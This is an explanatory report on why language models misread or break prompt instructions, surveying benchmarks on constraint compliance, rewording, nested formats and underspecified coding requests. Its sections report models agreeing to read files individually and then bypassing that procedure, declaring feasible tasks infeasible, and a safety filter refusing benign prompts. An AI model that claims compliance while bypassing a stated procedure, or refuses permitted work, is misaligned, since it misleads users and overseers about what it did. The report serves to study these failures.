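# Why language models misread or fail to follow what a prompt asks

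## What counts as misreading a prompt

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces more text. People use these models to answer questions, draft documents and write software, mostly by giving them instructions in ordinary language. The prompt is all the text a model receives before it answers. Sometimes a model doesn't do what the prompt asked, even though it is able to. For example, a user asks for a three-sentence summary and gets five sentences, or a programmer asks for a fix to one function and the model changes code throughout the file.

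Users tend to say that the model "didn't understand", which is too broad a description. A wrong guess about a vague request, a broken rule and an ordinary bug can look alike to the user, but a clearer request is an obvious remedy only for the wrong guess.

### What the model receives

Most users never see the whole prompt. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how one is assembled for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, a model that reads and edits files and runs commands. The prompt begins with general instructions, definitions of the tools the model may call, a message about which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask permission, any instructions from the developer's settings, the user's standing instructions, and a note of the current folder and command shell. Projects often keep standing instructions in a file such as AGENTS.md, which also goes into the prompt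 (InfoQ, 2026). The user's request comes last and may be a single line, such as one asking for a diagram.

The prompt then grows as the agent works. When the model asks to run a command, the agent runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again, possibly hundreds of times in one turn. Each new turn also includes the earlier ones. Because a model can handle only a limited amount of text at once, Codex eventually replaces a long conversation with a shorter version. An instruction from an hour ago may therefore reach the model in full but followed by a lot of command output, or only in condensed form.

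Each item also has a role, which indicates how much weight its content should have. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, ranks the roles in decreasing order of authority as system, developer, user and assistant. When instructions conflict, a developer's overrides a user's, and a later one overrides an earlier one at the same level. Text returned by a tool has no authority by default. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not fully meet this target.

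### From continuing text to following instructions

Software splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities, and the program picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Nothing in this process marks one sentence as an instruction and another as background, so the model has to learn the difference in training.

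*Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (Farajidizaji and Raina, 2026) briefly describes how models learn to follow instructions. Developers first pretrain a model on a very large body of text, usually to predict the next token. The model gains broad knowledge and learns to continue text plausibly, but a plausible continuation of a question may not be an answer. For example, the text after an exam question is quite likely to be another exam question. Developers therefore train the model further on instructions paired with good responses, a step known as instruction tuning.

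Reinforcement learning often follows. The model produces answers, each answer gets a score, and training makes high-scoring behavior more common. The scores may come from people comparing answers or from an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*). *The Instruction Gap* (Tripathi, Allu and Ahmed, 2026) traces the approach to InstructGPT, a 2022 OpenAI project whose tuned models followed users' intentions better than untuned models, even much larger ones.

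Models learn to follow instructions, and this tendency can be stronger for some instructions than for others. Tang and colleagues suspect that rewards for coding agents favor correct code and finished tasks because it is harder to measure whether an agent follows a developer's particular rules. They offer this as one explanation of their data and did not test it.

### What the user asked and what the user wanted

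The task specification is the part of the prompt where the user states what result they want and under what conditions. A constraint is one stated condition that the result or the way of working must meet. Intent is what the user wants, whether or not they state it in the prompt. Tang and colleagues make much the same distinction between instructions and intentions. OpenAI wants its models to respect both the literal wording of an instruction and its purpose.

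Intent is a difficult standard to apply because much of it never reaches the model. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that an assistant can rely only on what it can observe in the current interaction and rarely knows the user's full situation.

Suppose a user gives a coding model the list Ann, ann, Bob and writes, "Remove duplicates from this list of customer names, using only the standard library." The standard library is the set of modules that comes with a programming language, here Python. The sentence is the task specification, and "using only the standard library" is a constraint. The user's intent is unclear. If the user is about to send each customer a letter, Ann and ann are probably the same person entered twice, and the right result is Ann, Bob. If these are login names on a system that distinguishes capitals, all three should stay.

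### Misreading, non-compliance and inability

A model misreads a prompt when it acts on an interpretation the user did not mean. A program that returns Ann, ann, Bob is the result of a misreading for the user with the letters, even though it correctly implements the model's interpretation, but the same output is correct for the user with the login names. Identifying a misreading therefore requires some evidence of what the user wanted, not just the output.

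Non-compliance means breaking an instruction that was clear and within the model's ability. If a prompt says to use "only the standard library", importing pandas, a data-analysis package that does not come with Python, is non-compliance, because the instruction clearly rules it out and a few lines of plain Python would do the job.

Inability means that the model interprets the task correctly and follows the rules but still gets the work wrong. A bug that loses Bob is an example. A single failure like this does not show a permanent limit, because the model may have made a one-time mistake. Repeated runs would show whether it usually succeeds.

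Work on real systems draws similar distinctions. Tang and colleagues studied 16,118 episodes in which developers corrected or pushed back against a coding agent. They separate misread intent from constraint violation (the most common, at 38.33%) and faulty implementation. The misreadings were mostly reasonable guesses. In one, the developer asked for pagination and wanted explicit page navigation, but the agent built infinite scrolling. OpenAI's specification likewise separates misunderstanding a task from understanding it but making a mistake in execution. An assistant that deletes every file when a user says "clean up my desktop" has misunderstood the task.

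Vinay (2025), in *Failure Modes in LLM Systems*, classes ambiguous prompts as input failures and warns that people often misdiagnose the results as bad reasoning. That seems right. But Vinay also classes breaking task constraints as a reasoning failure, alongside inventing facts, which blurs the useful distinction between reasoning badly and not following instructions. A model that breaks a constraint by importing pandas may still have reasoned correctly about duplicates. Tripathi and colleagues tested 13 models, most of them from 2025, on 600 business queries and found that equally accurate models could differ in how well they followed instructions. Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-4.1-mini were both right 86% of the time, but they committed 731 and 1,077 instruction violations respectively.

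In this report, "understand" describes behavior. A model understands the request about customer names if it does what the user meant, and still does so when the names or the phrasing change. Philosophers disagree about whether language models understand anything in a deeper sense. The definitions don't depend on the answer, because importing pandas breaks the rule whether or not the model has that deeper understanding.

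### Ambiguity, incompleteness and contradiction

Many misreadings begin with a defect in the request. *When Prompts Go Wrong* (Larbi, Bouyousfi and colleagues, 2025) takes its list of defects from requirements engineering, the part of software engineering that specifies what a program must do. A description is ambiguous if it has more than one interpretation, incomplete if it doesn't say what should happen for every kind of input in every kind of situation, and contradictory if some of its statements conflict.

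They show all of these on one small task, a function that computes the volume of a triangular prism. The model wrote a correct function from the original description. When the researchers left out the word "triangular", the model assumed that the base area would be given as an input. When they described the prism as a three-sided form "stretched across a distance", the function computed only the area of a triangle. When the description mixed requests for code and for a written formula, the model returned both. GPT-4 wrote the defective descriptions. Five researchers reviewed the full set and rated 85% as natural, and the team then repaired the ones that failed review.

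The request about customer names is itself ambiguous, because "duplicates" could mean identical strings or identical people. It is also incomplete, because the user doesn't say which spelling to keep or whether the order matters. If the user added "and use pandas for speed", the request would become contradictory. Importing pandas would then no longer be plain non-compliance, because the model would violate one of the user's instructions whether it imported pandas or not.

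The boundaries between these defects are loose. The missing rule about capitals, for example, could also be called an omission. A request with any of these defects is an "underspecified request", meaning that several different results would fit it. Tang and colleagues settled on a similarly broad category after finding that inconsistent instructions accounted for only 0.11% of cases and overlapped with underspecified ones.

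### Telling the failures apart

A researcher who wants to know which failure occurred can ask the model to restate the task, remove the constraint, or reword the request. With a user who wants Ann, Bob, the clean cases would go like this:

| Test | Keeps Ann and ann (misreading) | Imports pandas (non-compliance) | Loses Bob (inability) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask what the output should be and which rules apply | Wrong output, right rule | Right output, right rule | Right output, right rule |
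| Remove the library rule | Both spellings remain | The program is now acceptable | Bob is still missing |
| Add that capitals do not matter | The output is now right | pandas is still there | Bob is still missing |

In practice, a model can restate a prompt's constraints correctly and still depart from them. Kruthof (2026), in *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, had seven models develop research proposals from a brief with fixed constraints, while the user kept asking for something more novel or more elaborate. At intervals, a separate query asked the model to repeat the constraints, with the brief still in view. The final restatements were 97.3% accurate on average, yet many runs combined a correct restatement with a proposal that departed from a constraint. The share of such runs ranged from 7.9% for GPT-5.4 to 93.4% for Llama-3.3-70B with Claude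 Opus 4.6 as judge, and from 42.1% to 98.7% with GPT-5.4 as judge. The rates therefore depend heavily on the judge, and most of the cases that Opus flagged stretched a constraint rather than clearly breaking it. But human raters found more violations than the automatic judge did, so the gap between restating constraints and following them is real.

Kruthof asked for the constraints word for word, which shows that the text was still available to the model but shows little about how the model interpreted it. A model can copy out "remove duplicates" and still misinterpret which entries count as duplicates. Asking for the expected output on the list "Ann, ann, Bob" is a better check, because it shows whether the model treats "Ann" and "ann" as duplicates.

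A bad restatement is also weak evidence that a model misread the prompt. *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026) reports that ordinary fine-tuning on constraints made a model worse at stating them, and concludes that obeying a rule and being able to report it are different properties. The study tested only one small model, with five constraints on recipes. The reasoning some models write out before answering doesn't settle whether they misread the prompt either. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026) reports that the relevance of this reasoning to the constraint was almost unrelated to whether the final answer obeyed it.

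Removing the constraint is a test of ability. Farajidizaji and Raina use a close relative of it. They gave models the same multiple-choice question twice, once asking for the correct option and once for an incorrect one, and counted failures only on questions the model had answered correctly the first time:

failure rate = questions answered correctly under both instructions ÷ questions answered correctly under the ordinary instruction

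When told to choose a wrong answer to a set of reading-comprehension questions, the smallest model in the Qwen3.5 family still chose the correct one 95.72% of the time. The largest model tested did so 4.15% of the time. Lack of knowledge cannot explain the small model's result, because the measure excludes every question it could not answer. *MultiVerse* (2026) similarly found that agents that use tools passed every check on the result but broke an instruction in 30.6% of failed attempts.

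A model that removes duplicates with pandas, however, has not shown that it can do so without pandas. Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, avoid this problem by collecting tasks a model has solved, extracting constraints that its own answer already met, and adding them to the request, so the model has already shown that it can satisfy everything at once. Performance still fell. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept 85.0% of its successes on questions that require combining several facts, and GLM-Z1-32B kept 38.2% of its successes in coding. Length explains only part of the drop. On mathematics problems, six models kept between 92.6% and 97.9% of their successes when the researchers merely padded the request, and between 86.5% and 91.3% when they added the constraints. So a model might lose Bob only when the library rule is present,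 even if it would never have used pandas anyway, and neither "non-compliance" nor "inability" describes that case well.

If rewording a prompt adds information, such as that capitals do not matter, and the output then comes right, the model probably misread the original. Rewording that keeps the meaning tests stability instead. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) calls requests with much the same intent and slightly different wording "cousin prompts". In *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (2026), one roundabout phrasing of an instruction to produce an exact count lowered compliance by 20.5 percentage points compared with the plain version, and moving the target later in the sentence lowered it by 18.2. The models probably did not take the later position to mean a different number. They were able to follow the instruction and probably understood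 it, but they still complied less often.

Consistent behavior across rewordings can also mislead, because a system that ignores its instructions will behave the same way however they are worded. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) tested for this problem in robots that act on written commands by substituting the command for a different task, keeping the scene and the criterion for success the same, and measuring how much success remained. On one group of tasks, at most 67% of the success of a robot policy called π0.5 depended on the command. The equivalent test for the customer list would be to ask the model to sort the names instead. If they come back without duplicates, the original instruction may have had little to do with the original result.

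All of these tests require another run, and often only the first run's output exists. Even that output may not show whether a model followed instructions about how to work. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) points out, for example, that the final text doesn't reveal whether the model obeyed an order to read each file individually. Automatic scoring can also hide differences between failures. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) sorted 5,267 responses that a checker had marked identically as failures to write without a given letter. GPT-5.2 produced 493 of them, of which 443 were statements that the demand was infeasible that happened to contain the forbidden letter. Of Claude 4.5 Sonnet's 288 failures, 235 were real attempts that broke the rule.

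Without evidence from inside the model, people reading a log often cannot tell why the model failed. When two researchers labeled 100 of the episodes that Tang and colleagues collected, they agreed on the form of the failure 79% of the time and on its cause 65% of the time. Across the full set, the cause was labeled "cannot determine" in 26.85% of episodes.

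## How often models break clearly stated instructions

Published compliance rates run from 0% to 100%, sometimes for the same model on the same task. Some of that spread is real, because certain instructions are much harder for models to follow than others. But a lot of it comes from how researchers choose the instructions and count the failures.

### How researchers score compliance

The easiest way to measure how often models break instructions is to use constraints that a short program can check. If the prompt asks for a blog post of at least 400 words, the program counts the words but does not assess the post's quality. IFEval, a set of test prompts that Zhou and colleagues published in 2023, popularized this approach. *When Thinking Fails* (2025) describes it as 541 prompts, each with one to three constraints from a list of 25 types, such as word counts, formatting and keywords. A late-2023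 version of GPT-3.5 met every constraint in 61.6% of the prompts and GPT-5 did so in 95.9%, according to *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*. Strict scoring checks each response exactly as written, while loose scoring allows small formatting deviations, such as extra markup around the answer.

Code can't check whether a response keeps a calm tone or supports every claim, so researchers write a rubric (a list of criteria) and have a second language model judge the response against it. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (Purpura, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared its judge, GPT-4o-mini, with two human experts on 250 responses. Agreement was 0.82 and 0.83 between the judge and the two experts, and 0.94 between the experts themselves.

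The rule for turning a judge's marks into a pass also matters. Purpura and colleagues had the judge give a mark from 1 to 10 and set the pass mark at the halfway point. They treated partial scores from their checking programs the same way, so a response that only half met a requirement could pass. Under these rules, five of seven models got a perfect score for avoiding contradictions across thousands of responses, probably because the test was lenient rather than because the writing was flawless.

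Sometimes the judge is also one of the models being tested. In their study of business queries, Tripathi and colleagues used Claude 4 Sonnet, which came third, as the judge. They chose it because it matched human assessments best in preliminary tests, but their paper lists judges' bias toward their own output as a known problem with this method. The study also reports total violations, from 660 for GPT-5 to 1,330 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, which rank the models but don't show how likely a model is to break any one instruction.

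### Scoring each constraint or the whole prompt

Suppose a model answers two prompts with ten constraints each, and meets all ten in one answer and eight in the other. It has met 90% of the constraints, but only 50% of its answers are fully compliant. Mao and Chen (2026), in *IFHierBench*, report both scores:

per-constraint score = constraints met ÷ all constraints

whole-prompt score = responses that meet every constraint ÷ all responses

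Papers use different names for these scores. Purpura and colleagues use "prompt-level accuracy" to mean the share of constraints that a response meets, averaged over responses. It is much easier to do well on this measure than on the whole-prompt score above.

The gap between a model's score on individual constraints and its score on whole prompts grows quickly as a prompt adds constraints. If a model meets each constraint with probability *p*, and the constraints are independent, it meets all *n* of them with probability *p* to the power *n*. With 20 constraints and a 98% chance of meeting each, the model meets all of them about 67% of the time (0.98²⁰). At 95% per constraint, that falls to about 36%. To meet all 20 constraints 90% of the time, the model must meet each one about 99.5% of the time.

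Real constraints are rarely independent, as the 67% figure assumes. If a model follows each of 20 constraints 98% of the time, the share of responses that follow all 20 can range from 60%, if no two failures fall in the same response, to 98%, if all the failures fall in the same 2% of responses. The 67% figure is therefore near the low end of the range.

Some constraints conflict with each other. For nearly all the models that Purpura and colleagues tested, responses that met a target for easy readability were less likely to contain the required keywords. The correlation was −0.278 for Llama 3.3 70B. In Qwen3 8B, the correlation was −0.531 between following an instruction to begin with a special marker and following one to answer in JSON, a strict data format that programs can read. Those two instructions nearly contradict each other, since a marker placed before the JSON makes it invalid,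 so it would be harsh to count every failure there as non-compliance.

### From hundreds of constraints to thousands

IFEval prompts have at most three constraints. *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, 2025) introduced IFScale, a test with many more. Each prompt asked for a business report that included every word on a list, exactly as written. The lists were from 10 to 500 words long, in steps of 10. A program searched each report for the words. The researchers ran 20 models five times at each list length.

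In July 2025, the best model included 68% of the words when the list had 500. This score counts each word separately, so a typical report from that model left out about 160 of them.

The models got worse in different ways as the lists grew. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 were nearly perfect up to 150 words or more and then declined. GPT-4.1 declined steadily from the start. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 4 Scout dropped sharply early and then leveled off, and models with this pattern ended up at 7–15% accuracy. Most errors on long lists were omitted words rather than altered ones, such as "accountable" for "accountability". Llama 4 Scout omitted about 35 words for every one it altered.

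Most models still wrote coherent reports, but o3 and o4-mini did not, partly because they wrote so little. When asked to include a list of 500 words, o3 produced only about 1,500 tokens, so roughly every third word had to come from the list.

These results were soon outdated. In May 2026 the software vendor Arize reran the test and published the results as *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*. Arize first repeated the original experiment on three of the old models and got similar curves, within 3 percentage points on short lists and about 10 on the longest. Newer models scored 100% on 500 words, and their scores didn't fall much until Arize expanded the vocabulary to 10,000 words.

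GPT-5.5 did best, including 99% of the words on lists of up to 5,000, except for one dip at 4,000. Gemini 3.1 Pro also did very well up to 5,000. Claude Opus 4.7 included only about half the words at 5,000, and DeepSeek V4 Pro began to drop words at around 750 and missed nearly half at 2,000. Arize puts the new ceiling at around 2,000, up from 200–300 a year earlier, though it clearly depends on the model.

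Beyond their limits, the newer models often failed in ways other than leaving out words. Gemini sometimes used up its output allowance on reasoning and produced little or no report. GPT-5.5 sometimes stopped partway with a message that the report wasn't feasible, much as GPT-5.2 did when asked to write without a given letter. Claude's service refused many of the prompts, apparently because certain combinations of words triggered a safety filter. Arize had to remove the dangerous-looking words from the vocabulary and retry many times, so Claude's curve covers only the prompts that got through.

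The rerun was small, with 92 calls to GPT-5.5 and 56 to DeepSeek, and Arize sells tools for building and monitoring AI agents. Both concerns matter less because the jump was so large. A bigger limitation is that the test covers only keyword inclusion. A model can satisfy "include the word revenue" in one sentence, but it has to follow "never use the passive" in every sentence it writes. Arize concludes that developers can now put very long lists of standing instructions in one file, but acknowledges that the test supports this without proving it.

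### Small changes to the prompt

A model that scores 95.9% on IFEval might still fail when a user asks for the same thing slightly differently. To test this, *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* introduced IFEval++, which adds nine similar prompts, called cousins, to each of IFEval's 541 originals. For example, one original asks for a blog post on sleep with at least 400 words. Three of its cousins reword the request, three add a harmless constraint, such as one blank line between paragraphs, and three change the details, such as asking for around 450 words. A language model wrote the cousins, which were then screened for errors by a check that caught 2,997 of 3,000 deliberately flawed prompts.

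The measure is called reliable@k. A model gets credit for a group of *k* related prompts only if it passes all of them:

reliable@k = groups in which all *k* responses pass ÷ all groups

With *k* = 10, GPT-5 fell from 95.9% to 78.4%, the best result among 46 models. Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, had the worst drop, from 58.0% to 22.2%. The paper reports these as relative drops of 18.3% and 61.8%. People quote the 61.8% figure, but it describes a model that few would use for serious work.

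Part of the fall comes from requiring a model to pass every prompt. A model that passed each of ten prompts independently 95.9% of the time would pass all ten only 66% of the time, even if rewording made no difference. GPT-5 did better than that, so its failures cluster on certain tasks. But a perfectly consistent model would have stayed at 95.9%. The test therefore shows that models handle similar requests inconsistently, and is weaker evidence that rewording a request makes it harder.

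Rewording alone caused the fewest failures. GPT-5 passed an original prompt and its three reworded versions in 90.4% of cases, compared with 88.7% when the details changed and 86.5% when a constraint was added. Most of the instability therefore probably comes from carrying out a slightly different task rather than from failing to recognize the same request in other words. In a pilot experiment with Qwen3-8B, changing "at most 600" words to "at most 610" made many responses fail.

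A high IFEval score doesn't guarantee a high rank on the harder IFEval++, and a lower-ranked model can move up. Gemma 3 27B ranked 17th among the open models on IFEval and 7th on IFEval++. Users also can't rely on a model's stated confidence as a warning of failure. When the researchers asked two Qwen models how confident they were of following a given prompt, the answers predicted success barely better than guessing.

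### Constraints that depend on each other

The constraints in IFEval and IFScale form a flat list and apply to the whole response. Developers often want something more structured. In one prompt from Mao and Chen, the model must write a news brief as a JSON object with a headline and a list of three bullets of at most 15 words each. Two further rules apply only to the headline, which must contain two given words and have at most 60 characters.

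The test has 600 such prompts. A quarter are flat, and the rest have one, two or three levels of nesting. Programs check each constraint against the part of the response it applies to. The table gives percentage results for the three best of seven models.

| Model | Score | Flat | One level | Two levels | Three levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Whole prompt | 86.7 | 49.3 | 43.3 | 35.3 |
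| GPT-5.5 | Per constraint | 95.2 | 59.8 | 59.7 | 66.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Whole prompt | 78.7 | 42.0 | 28.0 | 22.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Per constraint | 93.0 | 60.3 | 56.7 | 61.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Whole prompt | 74.7 | 38.0 | 14.0 | 6.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Per constraint | 80.4 | 43.9 | 20.5 | 7.9 |

The sharpest drop comes with the first level of nesting. Mao and Chen suggest that this is because training prompts are mostly flat, which is plausible but untested. Deeper prompts also contain more constraints, so compounding explains some of the fall in the whole-prompt score. Scores also fall because a response fails every rule about the headline if the checking program can't find it, so one structural error can lose many points. This scoring makes sense for developers, because a headline of the right length is no use to software that can't read the JSON. But it makes the model appear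 to have ignored more separate instructions than it did.

In public software projects, 67.8% of 606 prompt templates that specified a format had at least one nested part, but only 25 went three or more levels deep. The drop at the first level of nesting therefore matters most for ordinary use.

In professional work, constraints often interact through their meaning as well as their position. Surge AI, a company that builds benchmarks and training data, wrote ComplexConstraints to test this. A judge model marks responses to 75 prompts against a total of 1,559 rubric criteria. In one prompt, a restaurant owner needs a weekly staff schedule that meets 18 interlocking conditions on languages, days off, dishwashers and religious restrictions on preparing pork. Some conditions apply only when others do, such as requiring extra front-of-house staff when a new employee is in training. Others are implicit,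 so the benchmark doesn't only test clearly stated instructions.

When Surge AI released the benchmark, the top models scored under 40%. The leaderboards that accompany Surge AI's *DAYJOB* now put Gemini 4 Hydrogen at 73.7% and GPT-6 Astra at 70.8%. The old and new scores may not be comparable, because the company doesn't state the scoring rule beside either. The score is probably stricter than the share of criteria met. On similar prompts, the small model Qwen3-4B met 57.9% of the criteria before any special training, and it is unlikely to be better than the top models that scored under 40%.

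If the score does require every criterion, a modest gain on individual criteria would be enough to produce the whole improvement. The prompts have about 21 criteria each. If the criteria are independent, a whole-prompt score of 40% corresponds to meeting each one about 96% of the time, and a score of 73.7% corresponds to about 98.5%.

Training can make models much better at following instructions. Surge AI trained Qwen3-4B on 1,000 similar examples, and the share of criteria it met rose from 57.9% to 73.4%, about the same as a model 60 times larger. Before training, it answered one scheduling task by writing "NEED COVERAGE" for every shift. Afterwards, it produced a complete schedule and flagged only the shifts nobody could fill. Surge AI has a commercial interest in showing that its data works, but the model also improved on two other benchmarks.

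The leaderboards also include HANDBOOK.md, a test in which an agent must follow a 100-page company handbook while working with a simulated company's tools. Gemini 4 Neon, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 share the top score of 52.3%. That is far below the near-perfect scores on keyword lists, but it doesn't measure compliance alone, because an agent can fail a task by breaking the handbook's rules or by doing the work badly. GPT-6 and Gemini 4 models appear only in Surge AI's results. The other tests described here used GPT-5.5 or models from its time and earlier.

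### Which constraints fail, and where they stand

Across the seven models that Mao and Chen tested, the constraint with the lowest pass rate was an exact number of characters (53.5%), followed by an exact number of words (67.3%). Stronger models now meet these constraints most of the time. GPT-5.5 passed 90.1% of the character tests and 96.7% of the word tests, while DeepSeek-R1 passed 28.5% and 37.0%. Mao and Chen point out that IFEval checks word counts but not exact character counts, so models may have had more training on word counts. If so, part of the rise in IFEval scores comes from training on the kinds of instruction that IFEval contains.

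Other weaknesses are specific to one model and hard to predict. Purpura and colleagues asked models to write marketing emails, memos and similar texts, with up to 20 constraints each. One constraint was to organize the body into lists using only dashes. Llama 3.3 70B complied 98.6% of the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 66.3%, and an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 7.0%. The same DeepSeek model did follow another formatting instruction, beginning its text with the required marker 92.2% of the time. An average over all the constraints would have hidden its specific weakness with dashed lists.

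Adding a persona to the prompt, meaning a description of the expert the model should play, can also affect how well the model follows instructions. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026) compared the same tasks and constraints with and without a persona. The persona encouraged a more specific and explanatory style, which sometimes interfered with following the explicit constraints. The effect varied by type of constraint.

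The evidence on how an instruction's position affects compliance is less consistent. In IFScale, Jaroslawicz and colleagues found that models were more likely to miss words from the last third of the list than from the first third. This bias was weak on short lists, peaked at around 150–200 words and then faded as models began to miss words throughout the list. Purpura and colleagues found that the Llama, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models also followed earlier constraints better, but Mixtral, Gemini and Claude did better on later ones. They suggest that differences in architecture may explain this, but say they cannot verify it for closed models. Putting the most important instruction first is therefore reasonable advice for some models but may be bad advice for others.

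### Instructions about how to work

All the tests so far assess the finished response, but a user may also care about how the model gets there. A simple case is an instruction about the intermediate reasoning that reasoning models write out before the answer.

In *ReasonIF*, Kwon, Zhu and colleagues (2025) paired 300 mathematics, science and common-sense questions with instructions such as to reason only in Chinese, in capital letters, without commas or under a word limit. They tested six open models and left out closed ones, whose reasoning they couldn't see. On average, the models followed the instructions in their reasoning 15.6% of the time, and the best model did so 25.0% of the time. When the same instructions applied to the answer instead, the models followed them 57.3% of the time on average.

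In one example, the prompt told DeepSeek-R1 to reason in fewer than five words. Its reasoning began with a sentence about the user wanting responses under five words, and that sentence was already over the limit.

Even the low figure includes some compliance by chance. The researchers set each word limit so that a model that ignored it would still comply about 20% of the time, and English was one of the seven languages a prompt could demand. Every model scored zero on capital letters and JSON. Some of these failures may not count as non-compliance, because a model that can write its answer in capitals may have little control over the form of its reasoning. Further training on suitable examples raised one model's score from 11% to 27%, so training can fix at least some of the problem.

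Instructions about actions matter more in practice. *The Compliance Gap*, a May 2026 study by Kwan Soo Shin, used logs of models' tool calls to check whether they had followed a procedure. In the main experiment, six models were told to check 50 files by reading each one individually, although a batch-reading tool was available. Under the default wording, no model complied in any of the 60 sessions. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to the procedure all ten times but bypassed it each time.

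That 0% is the main result, but it depends heavily on the wording. The study's shorthand for the default version is "check these files". Other versions addressed the model as a senior auditor, mentioned a deadline, or explicitly ruled out batch reading. Each entry in the table is the average compliance, in percent, over ten sessions.

| Model | Explicit ban | Deadline | Senior auditor | Default |
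|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100 | 100 | 31 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93 | 70 | 60 | 0 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 90 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10 | 30 | 10 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 48 | 62 | 0 |

Models that broke the instruction were often able to follow it. Four of the six complied at least 90% of the time once the prompt ruled out the shortcut. In other experiments, removing the batch tool raised average compliance from 0% to 74.7%, and a single correction from the user fixed the behavior in all 30 sessions where this was tested.

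Compliance also varied widely with the type of procedure. Averaged over the six models, it was 97% when they had to record a reason for each decision, 20% when they had to read three sources separately before comparing them, and 4% when they had to find and mask personal data before analyzing a file. The personal-data task had no batch tool, so the availability of a shortcut tool can't explain that failure.

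*The Compliance Gap* attributes the pattern to training that rewards what a model writes and ignores what it does. People who rate responses like written reasons, but they can't see the order of the model's hidden steps. This explanation fits the results, but the study didn't test it by varying the rewards. The paper also presents a proof that such gaps are inevitable under this kind of training, but the proof shows only that rewards based on text alone don't guarantee compliance. It doesn't show that a model must disobey, and the effect of an explicit ban suggests that many won't. All the models were fairly old by the time the study appeared, so the exact rates may not hold for current ones.

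Better models are less likely to solve the problem of detecting whether a model followed a procedure. When nine people read only the text output from a set of sessions, their majority verdict missed all 15 sessions in which the model had complied, so checking compliance requires the logs.

Models have become far better at satisfying many simple constraints at once, but an IFEval or IFScale score would do little to predict whether they still comply when an instruction is reworded, or whether they follow rules about process. For example, GPT-4o-mini recorded its reasons in every audit session but never read the files one by one until the prompt added some pressure or a ban. Users have to measure stability under rewording and compliance with process rules separately.

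## Unclear requests and the model's habit of settling on one reading

Compliance tests mostly use instructions with one clear meaning, but real requests often have several possible meanings, and the model has to settle on one. A simple way to detect an unclear request is to give it to the model several times and compare the results. For example, "remove duplicates" could mean either ignoring capitalization or respecting it, so some of the resulting programs should merge "Ann" and "ann" while others keep both. Several tools for programmers rely on this idea.

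Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, gave coding models descriptions that allowed several different programs. For many of these descriptions, every program a model wrote did the same thing, a result they call semantic collapse.

### Readings as groups of programs

Richter and Papadakis write the set of programs that would fit a description *d* as

I(d) = {P₁, P₂, …}

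The program the user wants, P*, is one of them, but the description doesn't say which.

Two programs can have no line in common and still do the same job, so the researchers sort programs by behavior. Programs P and P′ go in the same group if they give the same output for every input in a set of test inputs T:

P(x) = P′(x) for every x in T

Each group represents one reading of the description. A model has collapsed if all its programs fall into one group even though I(d) contains several readings.

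Collapse is benign if the model always writes the program the user wants, and detrimental if it always writes a different one. Suppose a model's programs always treat "Ann" and "ann" as the same name. Although two users see the same programs, the collapse is benign for the one sending letters and detrimental for the one working with login names.

Groups correspond only roughly to readings. A bug puts a program in a group of its own, even if the model interpreted the task the same way as in its other attempts. Two readings end up in the same group if no test input separates them, which would happen here if none of the test lists contained two spellings of one name.

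### How many identical samples are enough

To test for collapse, Richter and Papadakis take one program from the model, run it on the test inputs and record the outputs. Then they do the same with another program and compare the outputs. If any output differs, they stop, because the model has produced two behaviors. Otherwise they continue, up to a limit of *k* programs. If all *k* agree, they count the model as collapsed on that task.

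The next program might still have been different. Suppose that each new program has a probability ε of behaving differently from the ones so far. The probability that *k* independent programs all miss the alternative is (1 − ε)ᵏ. Setting this to at most δ and solving for *k* gives

k = ⌈log δ / log(1 − ε)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the ratio is 28.4, so *k* is 29. After 29 identical programs, one can be 95% confident that at most a tenth of the model's programs would behave differently.

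The main experiments used only ten programs per task. By the same formula, even if all ten are identical, up to about 26% of the model's output could behave differently. With 25 identical programs, the limit falls to about 11%, and reaching 1% takes about 300 programs. Richter and Papadakis estimate that generating 300 per task with Claude Sonnet 4.5 would cost over $391 for the 378 tasks of MBPP+, a set of short Python problems with extensive tests. Ten programs per task cost about $13.

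For some models, the number of programs sampled matters a lot. On an ambiguous version of the MBPP tasks, Qwen3-32B appeared to have collapsed on 73.0% of tasks after ten programs, but on only 23.8% after 25. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 59.8% to 52.6%. So on many tasks Qwen could produce a program that behaved differently but rarely did, while Claude's choices were much more stable.

Sampling more programs from a model can't show that a description is clear. Three hundred identical programs would show only that the model nearly always picks the same reading, which it might do even for a very vague request.

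### The largest value in a mixed list

MBPP task 294 is to write a function that finds the maximum value in a heterogeneous list, one that mixes types such as integers, decimals and strings. The description doesn't specify whether decimals count or how to handle strings. Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently wrote functions that return the largest number, whether integer or decimal, but the tests require the largest integer. For the list 3, 7.5, "red", Claude's function would return 7.5 instead of 3.

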